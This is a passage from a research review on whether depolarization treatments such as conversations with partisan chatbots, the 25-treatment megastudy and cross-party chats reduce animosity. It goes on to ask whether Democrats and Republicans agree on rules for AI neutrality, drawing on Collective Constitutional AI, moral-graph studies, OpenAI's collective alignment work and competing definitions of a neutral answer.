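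*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of a speaker's party and opinion separately, which is hard to do with human partners. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with a chatbot. The researchers randomly decided which party the chatbot claimed to belong to and whether it agreed with the participant. The table compares three of the groups with participants whose chatbot claimed to belong to their own party and agreed with them. Before the conversations, participants rated their own party an average of 47.5 points above the other party.

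| The chatbot's party and opinion | Change in the gap between the two ratings | Main source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points | Warmer feelings toward the other party |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points | Warmer feelings toward the other party |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points | Cooler feelings toward own party |

The middle result disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. They suspect it came from the chatbot's instructions to stay civil. An opponent who agrees seems to help most because people do not expect agreement, but the surprise may mislead them. Participants who met an agreeing opponent came to see the other party as 11.3 points closer to their own position, although the chatbot had been randomly assigned to agree. They were also less satisfied with conversations that challenged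 their expectations.

None of the conversations changed people's own positions on the issue they discussed. In a follow-up at least four weeks later, which 82 percent of participants completed, the effects on feelings had disappeared. The only remaining difference was that people who had met a dissenter from their own party still saw that party as further from their own views.

Chatbots have been less successful when they argued for moderation instead of speaking for an opponent. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which a chatbot spent six minutes encouraging people to take more moderate views on US support for Ukraine. This reduced partisan animosity modestly, and only among some participants.

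When an AI presents the other side's perspective, it can also discourage people from considering that perspective themselves. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes discussions in which an AI agent spoke for Chinese international students. Three participants relied on the agent to consider the other side's perspective and focused on reaching agreement from their own position. One recalled "thinking that GroupEnvoy would handle that for me."

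### What the listener learns

Perspective-taking seems to soften feelings when people learn something true about their opponents that is better than they expected. In Lira Luttges and colleagues' study, Democrats had more mistaken beliefs to correct than Republicans, and they warmed more. In both parties, people whose beliefs became more accurate also tended to warm more. Someone who only imagines an opponent doesn't get this correction, and may rehearse a caricature or arguments they find unconvincing. The risk is greater when the opponent is attacking, as the campus speaker was, because people who care about their own side then have a reason to be angry.

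If accurate information is what reduces conflict, it will do so only to the extent that partisans are wrong about each other. Suppose a Republican believes that Democrats want chatbots to refuse to discuss conservative ideas. A Democrat who explains that they only want false crime statistics corrected may seem more reasonable than the Republican expected. But some Democrats do want the chatbot to say that the case against shifting police funding is weak, and hearing this would confirm the Republican's fear. Better understanding would not remove real differences like the one Appel and colleagues found over false headlines.

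People who write rules for chatbots could benefit from hearing opponents even if their feelings toward those opponents never change, because they need to know in advance which sentences each side will find unfair. They would learn this better by asking people who hold the view than by imagining what those people might say, and they could write down the answers before the goodwill faded.

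## How large are depolarization effects, how long do they last, and what do they change?

Besides real and simulated conversations with opponents, researchers have tried to reduce partisan animosity with videos, quizzes, meditation and messages from politicians. For a long time it was hard to tell which worked best, because teams used different measures and recruited different kinds of participants.

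### Twenty-five treatments in one experiment

Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, compared 25 treatments in a single online experiment with 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. They chose the treatments from 252 ideas submitted by academics and civic organisations. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the treatments or to a comparison group. Each treatment took about eight minutes, according to the University of Rochester's *Research-backed ways to bridge America's political divide*.

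Everyone then answered the same questions on scales from 0 to 100. The animosity score averaged a feeling thermometer with a measure of how participants divided 50 cents of real money between themselves and a stranger from the other party.

| Outcome | Average without treatment | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 of 25 | 10.5 points |
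| Support for undemocratic practices by one's own party, such as rejecting an election it lost | 26.5 | 6 of 25 | 5.8 points |
| Support for violence by one's own party | 10.8 | 5 of 25 | 2.8 points |

The treatment that reduced animosity most, by 10.5 points, was a beer commercial. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes a commercial in which six people state their views on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then assemble furniture in pairs. They learn how strongly they disagree with their partner only afterwards. They can then leave or discuss their differences over a beer, and all three pairs stay.

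Telling people that the news media stir up conflict to keep their audience, and that most people in both parties are tired of it, lowered animosity by 10.2 points. Reminding people of a shared American identity lowered it by 9.2 points, and showing them videos of sympathetic people with unexpected views lowered it by 9.0.

These four treatments show people a likeable opponent or a group that both parties belong to, and the message about the media also gives them a common adversary. None of the four asks anyone to be impartial. The treatment most like a veil of ignorance did much worse, lowering animosity by 1.8 points, one of the smallest effects in the study. Participants in it read that people's surroundings and experiences shape their political beliefs, gave their views on divisive issues, and then answered again as if they had been born into different circumstances. Reading how an opponent's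 views grew out of suffering, such as the murder of a friend, lowered animosity by only 2.1 points. A message about the usefulness of empathy, similar to the one in Santos and colleagues' experiments, did better and ranked sixth.

This result gives little reason to hope that partisans who imagine a different upbringing will like each other much more. But it was not a fair test of the veil, which is meant to change which rule people choose, not how they feel about people who would choose differently.

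### How much is five points?

On average, the 25 treatments reduced animosity by 5.0 points. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and found a similar average gain of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

The two teams give very different impressions of how large this effect is. Voelkel and colleagues equate 5 points with about eight years of rising animosity, because Americans' feelings toward the other party cooled by roughly 0.6 points a year between 1978 and 2016. Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* points out that the gain is smaller than the 7 percent rise in animosity between the 2016 and 2020 elections. At that faster pace, an average treatment undoes about three years of rising animosity. In the megastudy, 5 points would take a typical participant from 68 to 63 on the animosity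 scale (*d* of about 0.24).

According to Dartmouth, where Westwood works, people lose three-quarters of the gain within a week and nearly all of it within two. That leaves about 1.35 of the original 5.4 points after a week.

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 megastudy participants again after about two weeks, retesting ten of the treatments that had reduced animosity, including the seven strongest. On average, only 32 percent of the original reduction remained, though six of the ten treatments still had a statistically significant effect. Accounts of the megastudy sound more hopeful. For example, Grossmann (2023), in *How to reduce partisan animosity*, introduced an interview with Robb Willer, one of the megastudy's leaders, with the words "The effects lasted."

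The table converts these percentages into points. The second row assumes that the effect keeps shrinking by three-quarters each week. The last two rows apply the megastudy's average of 32 percent to an average treatment and to the strongest one.

| | Initial gain | Share left | Points left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier studies, after one week | 5.4 | 25% | 1.35 |
| Earlier studies, after two weeks | 5.4 | 6% | 0.3 |
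| Megastudy, average treatment after two weeks | 5.0 | 32% | 1.6 |
| Megastudy, strongest treatment after two weeks | 10.5 | 32% | 3.4 |

Much of the disagreement is about what "lasted" means. With thousands of participants, researchers can detect an effect of a point or two, so an effect can be statistically significant even after most of it has faded. The megastudy's follow-up also focused on the strongest treatments, while Holliday and colleagues averaged over strong and weak ones. Voelkel and colleagues conclude that a single short online treatment is usually not enough. It is still unclear whether the best treatments keep a third of their effect after two weeks or almost none of it.

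Effects on democratic attitudes were even less durable. Voelkel and colleagues retested ten effects on support for undemocratic practices or violence, and only one was still significant. Of the original reduction in support for undemocratic practices, 7 percent remained.

The most effective treatment against undemocratic practices asked participants to guess how many of their opponents supported such practices, then told them the true figure was much lower. *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), an account of research by Westwood and colleagues, reports that people's beliefs about their opponents' support for undemocratic practices vary greatly over time, more than their other answers do. Someone who accepts a correction today may therefore hold a different belief next month.

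Holliday and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether more treatment would help. In one, with 3,500 people, some participants received several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, some received "booster shots" over time. Neither approach made the effect substantially larger or longer-lasting.

Simple arithmetic shows why boosters face a hard task. Suppose people repeat an average treatment every week, each dose works as well as the first, and three-quarters of the effect fades between doses. If the total effect just after a dose settles at *P*, then

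*P* = 5.4 + 0.25 × *P*, so *P* = 7.2 points

Just before the next treatment, only 1.8 points would remain. Even on these generous assumptions, weekly treatment would add less than 2 points to the peak. Repetition would produce a lasting change only if it made the effect fade more slowly, and there was no sign of that in the experiment.

### Talking to a real opponent

According to Dartmouth, Holliday and colleagues regard genuine dialogue as the most effective tool available, though hard to use on a large scale. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, tested dialogue by pairing Democrats with Republicans for video calls. Each pair spent about 12 minutes describing their idea of a perfect day. Some pairs learned just beforehand that they supported different parties, and the others were not told.

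In the first experiment, with 478 people, those who knew they were talking to an opponent rated the other party's voters 9 points higher on the feeling thermometer than those who didn't know (*d* = 0.34). They were also more likely to think that the other party's voters respected people like them. Both groups had the same kind of conversation with the same kind of partner, so the difference came from knowing that the partner was an opponent. About three months later, the difference in warmth had disappeared (*d* = −0.02).

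A second experiment, with 338 people, tested the effect of talking about politics. Talking about a perfect day again made people warmer toward the other party (*d* = 0.41). Talking about what they liked about their own party did not, and it left them feeling less listened to. Talking about what they disliked about the other party did not significantly improve their feelings either, although these pairs talked for about 18 minutes instead of 13 and came away thinking that dialogue between the parties was more important. In some of the recordings, the researchers heard many people agree with criticisms of their own party. With only about 85 people per topic, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

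This is discouraging for disputes over AI. The conversations that clearly helped were ones that avoided disagreement, but a Democrat and a Republican discussing a chatbot's answer on police funding would be talking about something they disagree on.

A British experiment is more encouraging. In *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, de Jong (2024) matched 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute text chats about immigration or redistribution. Nobody moderated the chats, and partners could see each other's party and opinion throughout. Sympathy for the other party's voters rose by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale (*d* = 0.43), about as large an effect as that of the perfect-day calls. Participants' opinions on the issue did not change significantly.

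The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because most of the British chats included some agreement. In 49 percent of them, the partners voiced only agreement, and in another 27 percent they disagreed but found some common ground. The other 24 percent consisted purely of opposing views. Partners' sympathy rose about 0.3 points less for each step between their opinions on a five-point scale. Santoro and Broockman, by contrast, asked people to discuss their choice of party, the one subject on which they were certain to differ.

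Some of the harmony in the British chats may have been politeness. When Conservatives learned that their partner would see their opinion, they stated a more moderate one than they had given privately a few days earlier. Labour voters did not. De Jong suspects that the Conservatives wanted to avoid an argument. A public dialogue about rules for chatbots could likewise make people seem to agree more than they do.

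Two to three weeks later, the gain in sympathy was no longer significant, but people were still more willing to discuss politics with the other side, by 0.53 points on the 11-point scale. This result is less certain than the immediate ones because the comparison group had also had its chats by then, so de Jong had to compare the later answers with that group's earlier ones. If it holds up, it matters for rule-making, because people who dislike each other can still negotiate as long as they are willing to talk.

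Kim and colleagues attribute their chatbot results to people's surprise when an opponent agrees, which fits both experiments. They also compared all the surprising partners (an opponent who agreed or an ally who disagreed) with the predictable ones. Surprising partners reduced the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 2.7 points more, and the perceived distance between the parties' positions on the issue by 6.7 points more.

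Kim and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, and among Republicans only the agreeing opponent had a significant effect. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* reports a related result from Britain and the United States. People who read a counterargument from a member of their own party were less polarized afterwards than people who read one from an opponent or a nonpartisan, though this result weakened after a correction for multiple tests. Kim and colleagues' follow-up showed that the effect of a surprising partner also fades.

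### Do warmer feelings change political judgments?

A Republican who comes to like Democrats more may still think a chatbot's answer on police funding is biased. For the dispute over AI, it matters whether warmer feelings toward the other party also change what people decide.

Santoro and Broockman looked for such changes immediately after the perfect-day calls. They asked, for instance, whether people would still vote for a candidate of their own party who had violated democratic norms, whether they wanted the parties in Congress to cooperate, and whether their policy views were closer to the other party's. They found no reliable change across nine of these outcomes.

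Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, tested the link more directly. In four of their five surveys, participants played three rounds of a game with someone they believed to be from the other party. That player could send them money, which the researchers tripled, and participants chose how much to send back. The other player sent some participants a large share every round and sent others nothing. Receiving the large share made participants feel much warmer toward the other party.

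Participants in two of the surveys then saw how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues. Those who had met a trusting opponent were no quicker to punish a representative for votes they disliked, although they should have been if animosity leads people to excuse their own side. They also did not become more supportive of democratic norms or of bipartisan legislators, and their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths did not differ. They did become more comfortable with the idea of mixing with members of the other party.

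Chu, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not improve anti-democratic attitudes*, a study of 8,385 people that used three treatments from earlier research. According to a summary by the Polarization Research Lab, all three treatments reduced animosity, but none significantly reduced support for political violence.

Voelkel and colleagues used their megastudy to test more broadly whether the treatments that reduced animosity most also did most to improve other attitudes. Academics and practitioners in the field had predicted that reductions in animosity would correlate at about 0.5 with reductions in support for both undemocratic practices and violence. The actual correlations were 0.25 for undemocratic practices and −0.02 for violence.

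These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 25 treatments. By a standard approximation, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.59 for undemocratic practices and from −0.41 to 0.38 for violence. The experts were therefore probably wrong about violence, but they may have been right about undemocratic practices. However, three treatments that reduced animosity increased support for undemocratic practices, including the highly effective message about a majority tired of conflict.

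Other attitudes correlated more closely with animosity across treatments. The correlation was 0.56 for willingness to vote for undemocratic candidates of one's own party, 0.60 for opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and 0.45 for rejecting facts that favour the other side, such as who lawfully won an election. Rejection of unwelcome facts could matter for chatbots, because users often judge answers that contain such facts. But these correlations do not show that warmer feelings changed the other attitudes, since a video can make opponents seem nicer and, separately, make cooperation seem more normal.

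The result on cooperation also conflicts with Broockman and colleagues' finding that warmth did not increase support for bipartisanship. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. The megastudy asked people how much they would like to see Democratic and Republican representatives work together. Broockman and colleagues showed people a real legislator's votes, either bipartisan or along party lines, and asked whether they approved of the legislator. They argue that people rely mostly on their feelings to answer a general question, but weigh other considerations, such as what the legislator did, when judging a specific decision. If they are right, a Republican who feels warmer toward Democrats may be readier to agree that AI should treat both parties fairly, but still judge the answer on police funding as harshly as before.

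The effects of reducing animosity may also depend on the country. University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an international experiment in which reducing animosity made people less willing to discriminate against opponents, more supportive of democratic principles and more open to compromise, but the treatment had no effect in the United States. Reducing animosity might therefore help more in disputes over AI in some other democracies than in the United States.

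### Changing positions instead of feelings

The conversation experiments changed people's feelings but not their positions on the issues. Another line of research targets disagreement about the issues. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in which an AI held a "Socratic dialogue" with people about contested policies. The AI prompted people to spell out the arguments for their own position and did not argue with them.

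The first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, compared the Socratic dialogue with writing down reflections, using an AI that helped participants manage their emotions, and using an AI that only corrected their grammar. People with extreme positions became significantly more moderate after the dialogue than after the other activities. The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID requirements, and compared the dialogue only with grammar correction. People with extreme positions again became more moderate. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments, so the effect extended beyond their survey answers.

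Grammar correction, the comparison task, also involves an AI working with a person's own text, so merely using an AI or putting an opinion into words is unlikely to explain the difference. An analysis of the transcripts suggests that people moderated because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved.

Financial incentives may explain why this result differs from that of Kurschilgen's experiment in Bonn, where people who stated their moral views went on to make choices that were further apart. A shared interest in money had kept those choices close, whereas people who give an opinion on abortion in a survey have no financial reason to give the same answer.

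The dialogue had its largest effects on abortion, the issue on which members of the two parties had agreed most at the start. The effects were concentrated among people who were unsure of their opinion, had little contact with the other party or were easily swayed by political leaders. Effects on the last group may be short-lived, because a leader could win these people back simply by repeating their old position.

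Moderating extreme positions can also leave most of the gap between parties in place. Suppose the two parties' averages are 50 points apart, a fifth of each party's supporters hold an extreme position on their own side, and the dialogue moves each of those supporters 10 points toward the middle. Each party's average then moves 2 points, and the gap shrinks from 50 to 46.

A month later, some but not all of the effects remained, and there was little change on issues people had not discussed. A dialogue meant to ease the AI dispute would therefore have to be about the chatbot rule itself, because a conversation about gun control would probably not make people more flexible about whether a chatbot should give both sides equal space.

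### Outside experiments

Participants in a paid survey sit through the whole treatment and hear nothing that contradicts it. Voelkel and colleagues warn that people outside the survey may be less attentive and will hear competing messages. One of their treatments was an advertisement in which the two candidates for governor of Utah in 2020 promised to respect the result of their election. It reduced support for both undemocratic practices and political violence by about 2 points. James Druckman, a political scientist who helped launch the megastudy, told the University of Rochester that nobody should expect to unify the country by playing the advertisement a few times.

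The megastudy team has tried to find out how the treatments work in ordinary settings. Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Democracy Challenge* describes a competition, funded in 2022, that gave researchers grants to work with civic organisations. They were to test some of the most effective treatments, measure whether the effects lasted and find out how to get more people to use the treatments. The description gives no results. The designers of the message about a majority tired of conflict have begun a follow-up study of whether people drop divisive news sources, unfollow accounts that make them angry at other Americans or delete social media apps. Cameron Hecht, one of the designers, told the University of Rochester that the early data looked promising, but gave no figures.

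Such tools can attract considerable public interest. Before the British experiment, the Dutch organisation Civinc opened the same chat platform to the public in the five weeks before the Netherlands' 2021 election. De Jong counts about 334,000 visits, including repeat visits, but the average visit lasted only three minutes and not every visitor found a partner. The few data Civinc kept suggest that the discussions increased sympathy for the other side. However, there was no randomly assigned comparison group, and people who choose to chat with an opponent are probably more open to liking one.

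Even paid volunteers often fail to start a conversation. Santoro and Broockman invited 4,506 people to their first experiment; 986 entered the online conversation room, and 478 managed to start a conversation. The field tests of story exchange avoided this problem by sending canvassers to voters, but this required training and paying the canvassers.

Holliday and colleagues conclude that lasting depolarization will probably require changes in how political leaders behave and in the incentives that reward conflict. Their experiments support the claim that the effects of short treatments do not last, but they did not test whether changing incentives would work better. Voelkel and colleagues likewise suggest working through political rhetoric, journalism, education and social media feeds, which reach people repeatedly.

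During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days, without the company's help. Some users saw fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. The changes shifted feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on the thermometer, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. That is less than half the immediate effect of an average survey treatment, but it didn't require users to complete an exercise.

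## Do opposing partisans want the same principles for AI?

Warmer feelings between the parties would matter less for AI if Democrats and Republicans already wanted the same rules. Since 2023, AI companies and research groups have run several exercises asking the public how chatbots should behave. Participants mostly supported objectivity and showing all sides, but the organisers rarely compared Democrats' answers with Republicans'.

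### Voting on a chatbot's rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project in which 1,002 US adults helped write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had read about or discussed generative AI. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and nonsense, 275 statements remained.

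Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. It then gave each statement a score:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 40 percent in the other scores 0.36, so the larger group cannot pass a rule that the smaller one rejects. The cutoff for the constitution was about 0.72, which a statement could reach with 85 percent support in each group.

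Several statements about impartiality passed. Under the final constitution, the model should be "as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic," reflect all sides of a situation and prefer facts to opinions. The final constitution emphasised these aims more than Anthropic's constitution for Claude did at the time. Statements that ranked the common good above individual liberty, or the reverse, divided the two groups and did not pass. A statement that AI should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had little support overall.

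Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation could transcend partisan divides. But their two groups were not political parties, and they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group. High overall agreement still limits how far the parties could have differed on the most popular statements. Suppose Republicans cast 30 percent of the votes on a statement and 95 percent of all voters agreed with it. Even if everyone else agreed, at least 83 percent of Republicans must have agreed too. If overall agreement was 85 percent, however, Republicans could have been evenly split. The parties could have differed even more on the DEI statement, because a statement with 30 percent support overall could have the support of every Republican and nobody else.

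Most people in both parties therefore probably endorsed the most popular general principles, but it is less clear what they were endorsing. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity, which seemed to have two effects on the model the researchers trained on it. Asked whether climate change was real, the model disclaimed any judgment of its own but cited the scientific consensus that it is, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution only declined to judge. The public's model also seemed to decline to answer survey questions about politics more often than Anthropic's.

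Both responses are reasonable readings of "objective", but somebody has to decide which questions are matters of evidence and which are matters of opinion. The two users who argued about police funding could both vote for objectivity and still disagree about which questions are which. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle but not on how to apply it, and they suggest showing future participants examples of model behaviour. They also did not ask people to choose between conflicting principles.

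### Restating a position on abortion as a value

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that principles like these are too vague to guide a model. One of the public's principles was to choose the response with "the most good qualities." In their own study, which OpenAI funded, they asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should pay attention to in a specific situation. The participants matched the US population in age, sex and party, and each chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. One was about a child who refused to do homework, another was about the weapons rioters carried on January 6, 2021, and in the third, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do.

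One participant replied that the girl should not do it, because life is sacred to God and abortion is murder. The process turned this reply into a value in four steps:

1. **Asking for a personal experience.** A chatbot based on GPT-4 asked about a difficult decision that faith had guided. The participant recalled once thinking that they were pregnant. They would have had an abortion at the time, but had since matured in their faith and stopped being pro-choice.
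2. **Asking what mattered.** The participant mentioned their fear, other people's feelings, the full consequences of the decision and guidance from the Bible.
3. **Writing a card.** The chatbot summarised these answers as a value called "Religious Adherence," which meant that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs.
4. **Comparing values.** GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

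The highest-ranked value in the religious part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth." Under this value, ChatGPT should consider the girl's own relationship with her faith and the importance of her conscience.

This participant began with a claim about abortion on which the two sides disagree, but the process set that claim aside and ended with a rule about giving advice. A supporter of abortion rights could easily accept the rule because it leaves the decision to the girl, which the participant's first reply did not. If a chatbot followed the rule and the girl decided to have an abortion, the participant might object as strongly as before.

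This may not be a flaw, because a chatbot needs a rule for responding to the girl, and people can agree on one without agreeing about abortion. The cards are also more specific than a word such as "fair", since each lists things for the model to notice. It is harder to tell whether Democrats and Republicans really converged on these values.

Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the team's initial report on the study, says opposing partisans did want the same principles. To confirm this, the team searched the data for cases in which a Republican and a Democrat supported different values but both judged a third value wiser than their own. Such cases show that agreement across party lines is possible, but not how common it is. An arrow required broad agreement among everyone who voted on it, not a majority in each party.

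The team discarded only 2 of 71 possible arrows because people disagreed about the direction. But each of the 500 participants judged just three stories, which gives about 1,500 judgments, or at most about 21 per arrow on average. If a third of these came from Republicans, a typical arrow had about seven Republican judgments, too few to tell whether the parties differed.

The stories may also have created some of the agreement. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. They could measure this effect by showing other participants a story in which the same person's values change in the opposite direction.

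Participants liked the process, and Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89 percent considered their own value's place in the graph fair. The paper also treats this figure as evidence that people whose value lost endorsed the winning value over their own. But people can consider a result fair and still prefer the losing side, as voters sometimes do after an election. The participants also never used a model trained on the graph, and the Meaning Alignment Institute expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has consequences that some people dislike.

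"All sides" was popular in the Anthropic project, but participants in the moral graph study thought it wiser to help people think critically about different perspectives than to give them a bulleted list of viewpoints. These findings do not directly contradict each other, because the two studies asked different people different questions. But people who want balance in general may not want a list of arguments when someone asks for help with a painful decision.

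### Ranking answers instead of rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's rankings of possible answers with rankings based on the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four answers to each of several sensitive requests. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

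On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on requests about objectivity and fairness. The gaps were mostly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure measures how often participants agreed with a model's interpretation of OpenAI's rules, not how often they agreed with each other, and OpenAI did not report results by party. If Democrats and Republicans each agreed with the model on 80 percent of choices between two answers, but disagreed with it on different choices, they would disagree with each other 40 percent of the time.

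The rules are also open to interpretation. OpenAI gives the example of a statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Different readings of this statement could lead to different rankings.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons behind these preferences. The same participants had rated criteria for a good answer to each request and could add their own. For one request, about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants on average wanted the answer to give arguments for and against so that users could reach their own conclusion. They gave a negative average rating to a criterion calling for a clear, one-sided stance instead of a purely balanced summary. But they gave a positive average rating to a criterion calling for the answer to stay neutral unless the evidence for one side was overwhelming.

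These criteria closely match the dispute over police funding. If the evidence strongly favoured one side, a person who wanted only the arguments and a person who wanted a verdict would prefer different answers. The ratings do not show how many people held each view, because an average can hide a minority, and when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. The researchers also produced a shorter list of highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. For basic income, this list includes thorough pros and cons but omits the exception for overwhelming evidence. Anyone who read only the shorter list could overestimate the consensus, because the researchers chose criteria that did not conflict. They warn that the list often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

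In a follow-up with 982 people, the researchers tested how well the criteria predicted people's choices between new answers. People preferred the answer that better met the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The answers were harder to tell apart because they were all versions of the same original, but even so, detailed criteria for a specific request predicted individual preferences only modestly well. Hitzig and colleagues did not compare parties either, so it is unclear how much of the remaining disagreement was partisan.

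### Two meanings of fair treatment

Research on algorithms that make decisions about people shows how far the parties can differ when following a principle means giving something else up. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 adults to choose between two algorithms for decisions about loans, insurance or health care. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores characteristics such as sex and race but may make more mistakes about some groups than others. An "equal impact" algorithm reduces that difference in mistakes but is less accurate overall.

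Democrats chose equal impact with a probability of 66 percent, independents 54 percent and Republicans 33 percent. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose it whether the disadvantaged group was women, people of colour or people with disabilities. A follow-up with 594 people used concrete numbers instead of abstract percentages, and the results barely changed from the first study, at 66 percent for Democrats and 34 percent for Republicans.

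Support for equal impact fell in both parties as its accuracy dropped. When it was 20 percentage points less accurate, even Democrats preferred equal treatment, and when it was only 5 points less accurate, Republicans were about evenly divided. The parties therefore disagreed about how much accuracy to give up for equality between groups.

A veil of ignorance might not settle this. In one version of the follow-up, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly denied loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. The equal impact algorithm wrongly denied 15 of every 100 in each group. If half of qualified applicants are women, a qualified applicant who does not know their own sex has a 15 percent chance of a wrong denial under either algorithm, so self-interest gives them no reason to prefer either. They would have to decide whether unequal errors are wrong in themselves,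 and how much the bank's overall accuracy matters.

A chatbot that applies one standard of evidence to every claim may similarly correct one party's politicians more often than the other's. Some people would call that fair because the standard is the same, while others would call it biased because one party is corrected more. Partisans would not necessarily take the same sides as they did on loans. A Republican who supports equal treatment by a bank might object to equal treatment by a chatbot if it led to Republicans being corrected more often.

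### What recent polls can tell us

Polls that compare the parties' views on whether chatbots are biased and whether they should stay neutral are hard to find, though recent polls break down related attitudes by party. The clearest evidence on which way people think chatbots lean comes from studies that had them rate actual answers. In those studies, people in both parties mostly saw a lean to the left.

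Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* surveyed 1,000 people in March 2026 and found that 59 percent of Republicans, 63 percent of Democrats and 67 percent of independents were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate to vote for. The gap between Republicans and Democrats could be chance in a poll of this size. Most people in both parties are wary of a chatbot's influence on their own vote, which might lead them to support a rule against political advice. But they could also be uncomfortable because they expect factual errors or would rather decide for themselves, and neither reason implies a view about balance.

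The parties differ more in their general attitudes to AI. In a Harris Poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern. One plausible reason is that a Republican administration was now in charge of regulation. If so, some people's support for a neutrality rule may depend on who would enforce it, even if they like its wording.

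### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned Democrats and Republicans to an impartiality framing before asking them to judge a rule for AI's political behaviour. The harvest game experiments did randomly assign a veil of ignorance, but the rule was about virtual trees. Mourali and colleagues varied the costs of each algorithm without asking anyone to set aside their own position. The moral graph study came closest in subject, since its chatbot steered people away from political slogans, but it had no comparison group, so the researchers could not tell whether the process brought the parties together or they would have agreed anyway.

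The choice of rule would matter as much as the framing in such an experiment. Support for "AI should be unbiased" is probably already too high in both parties for any framing to raise it much. A rule about when a chatbot should say that one side's evidence is stronger would leave more room for support to rise, so it would better test whether a framing helps.

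## Do opposing partisans agree on which AI answers are neutral?

People who endorse the same rule may still disagree about which answers follow it. Several research teams have therefore asked Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. The teams define neutrality differently, so an answer that is neutral under one definition can be biased under another.

### Four definitions of a neutral answer

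Suppose again that a user asks a chatbot whether the city should shift some police funding to social services. By the simplest definition, its answer is neutral if readers do not think it favours a party. A stricter definition requires the answer to include every reasonable view. Fisher and colleagues call this reasonable pluralism, a term from Rawls, who deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. The chatbot could also try to stay neutral by refusing to answer.

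Stray and colleagues propose a definition of neutrality called maximum equal approval. They discard any answer if another answer has higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one whose approval is most equal between the two sides.

| Definition | The chatbot declines to discuss police funding | The chatbot gives each side a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
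| No perceived slant | Neutral, if readers see no lean in the refusal | Neutral, if readers see no lean |
| All reasonable views | Not neutral | Neutral, if there is no reasonable third view |
| Refusal | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Maximum equal approval | Probably not neutral, since both sides are likely to prefer some other answer | Neutral, if no other answer beats it and none of the rest is more equal |

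The definitions also conflict in practice. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), which proposes a framework for evaluating language models, cites research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that found a moderate correlation between covering more viewpoints and lower political neutrality. One possible reason is that a fuller answer gives every reader more to object to. Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint always improves an answer's score on Poole-Dayan's measure of coverage, but under their own definition it can lose another group's approval.

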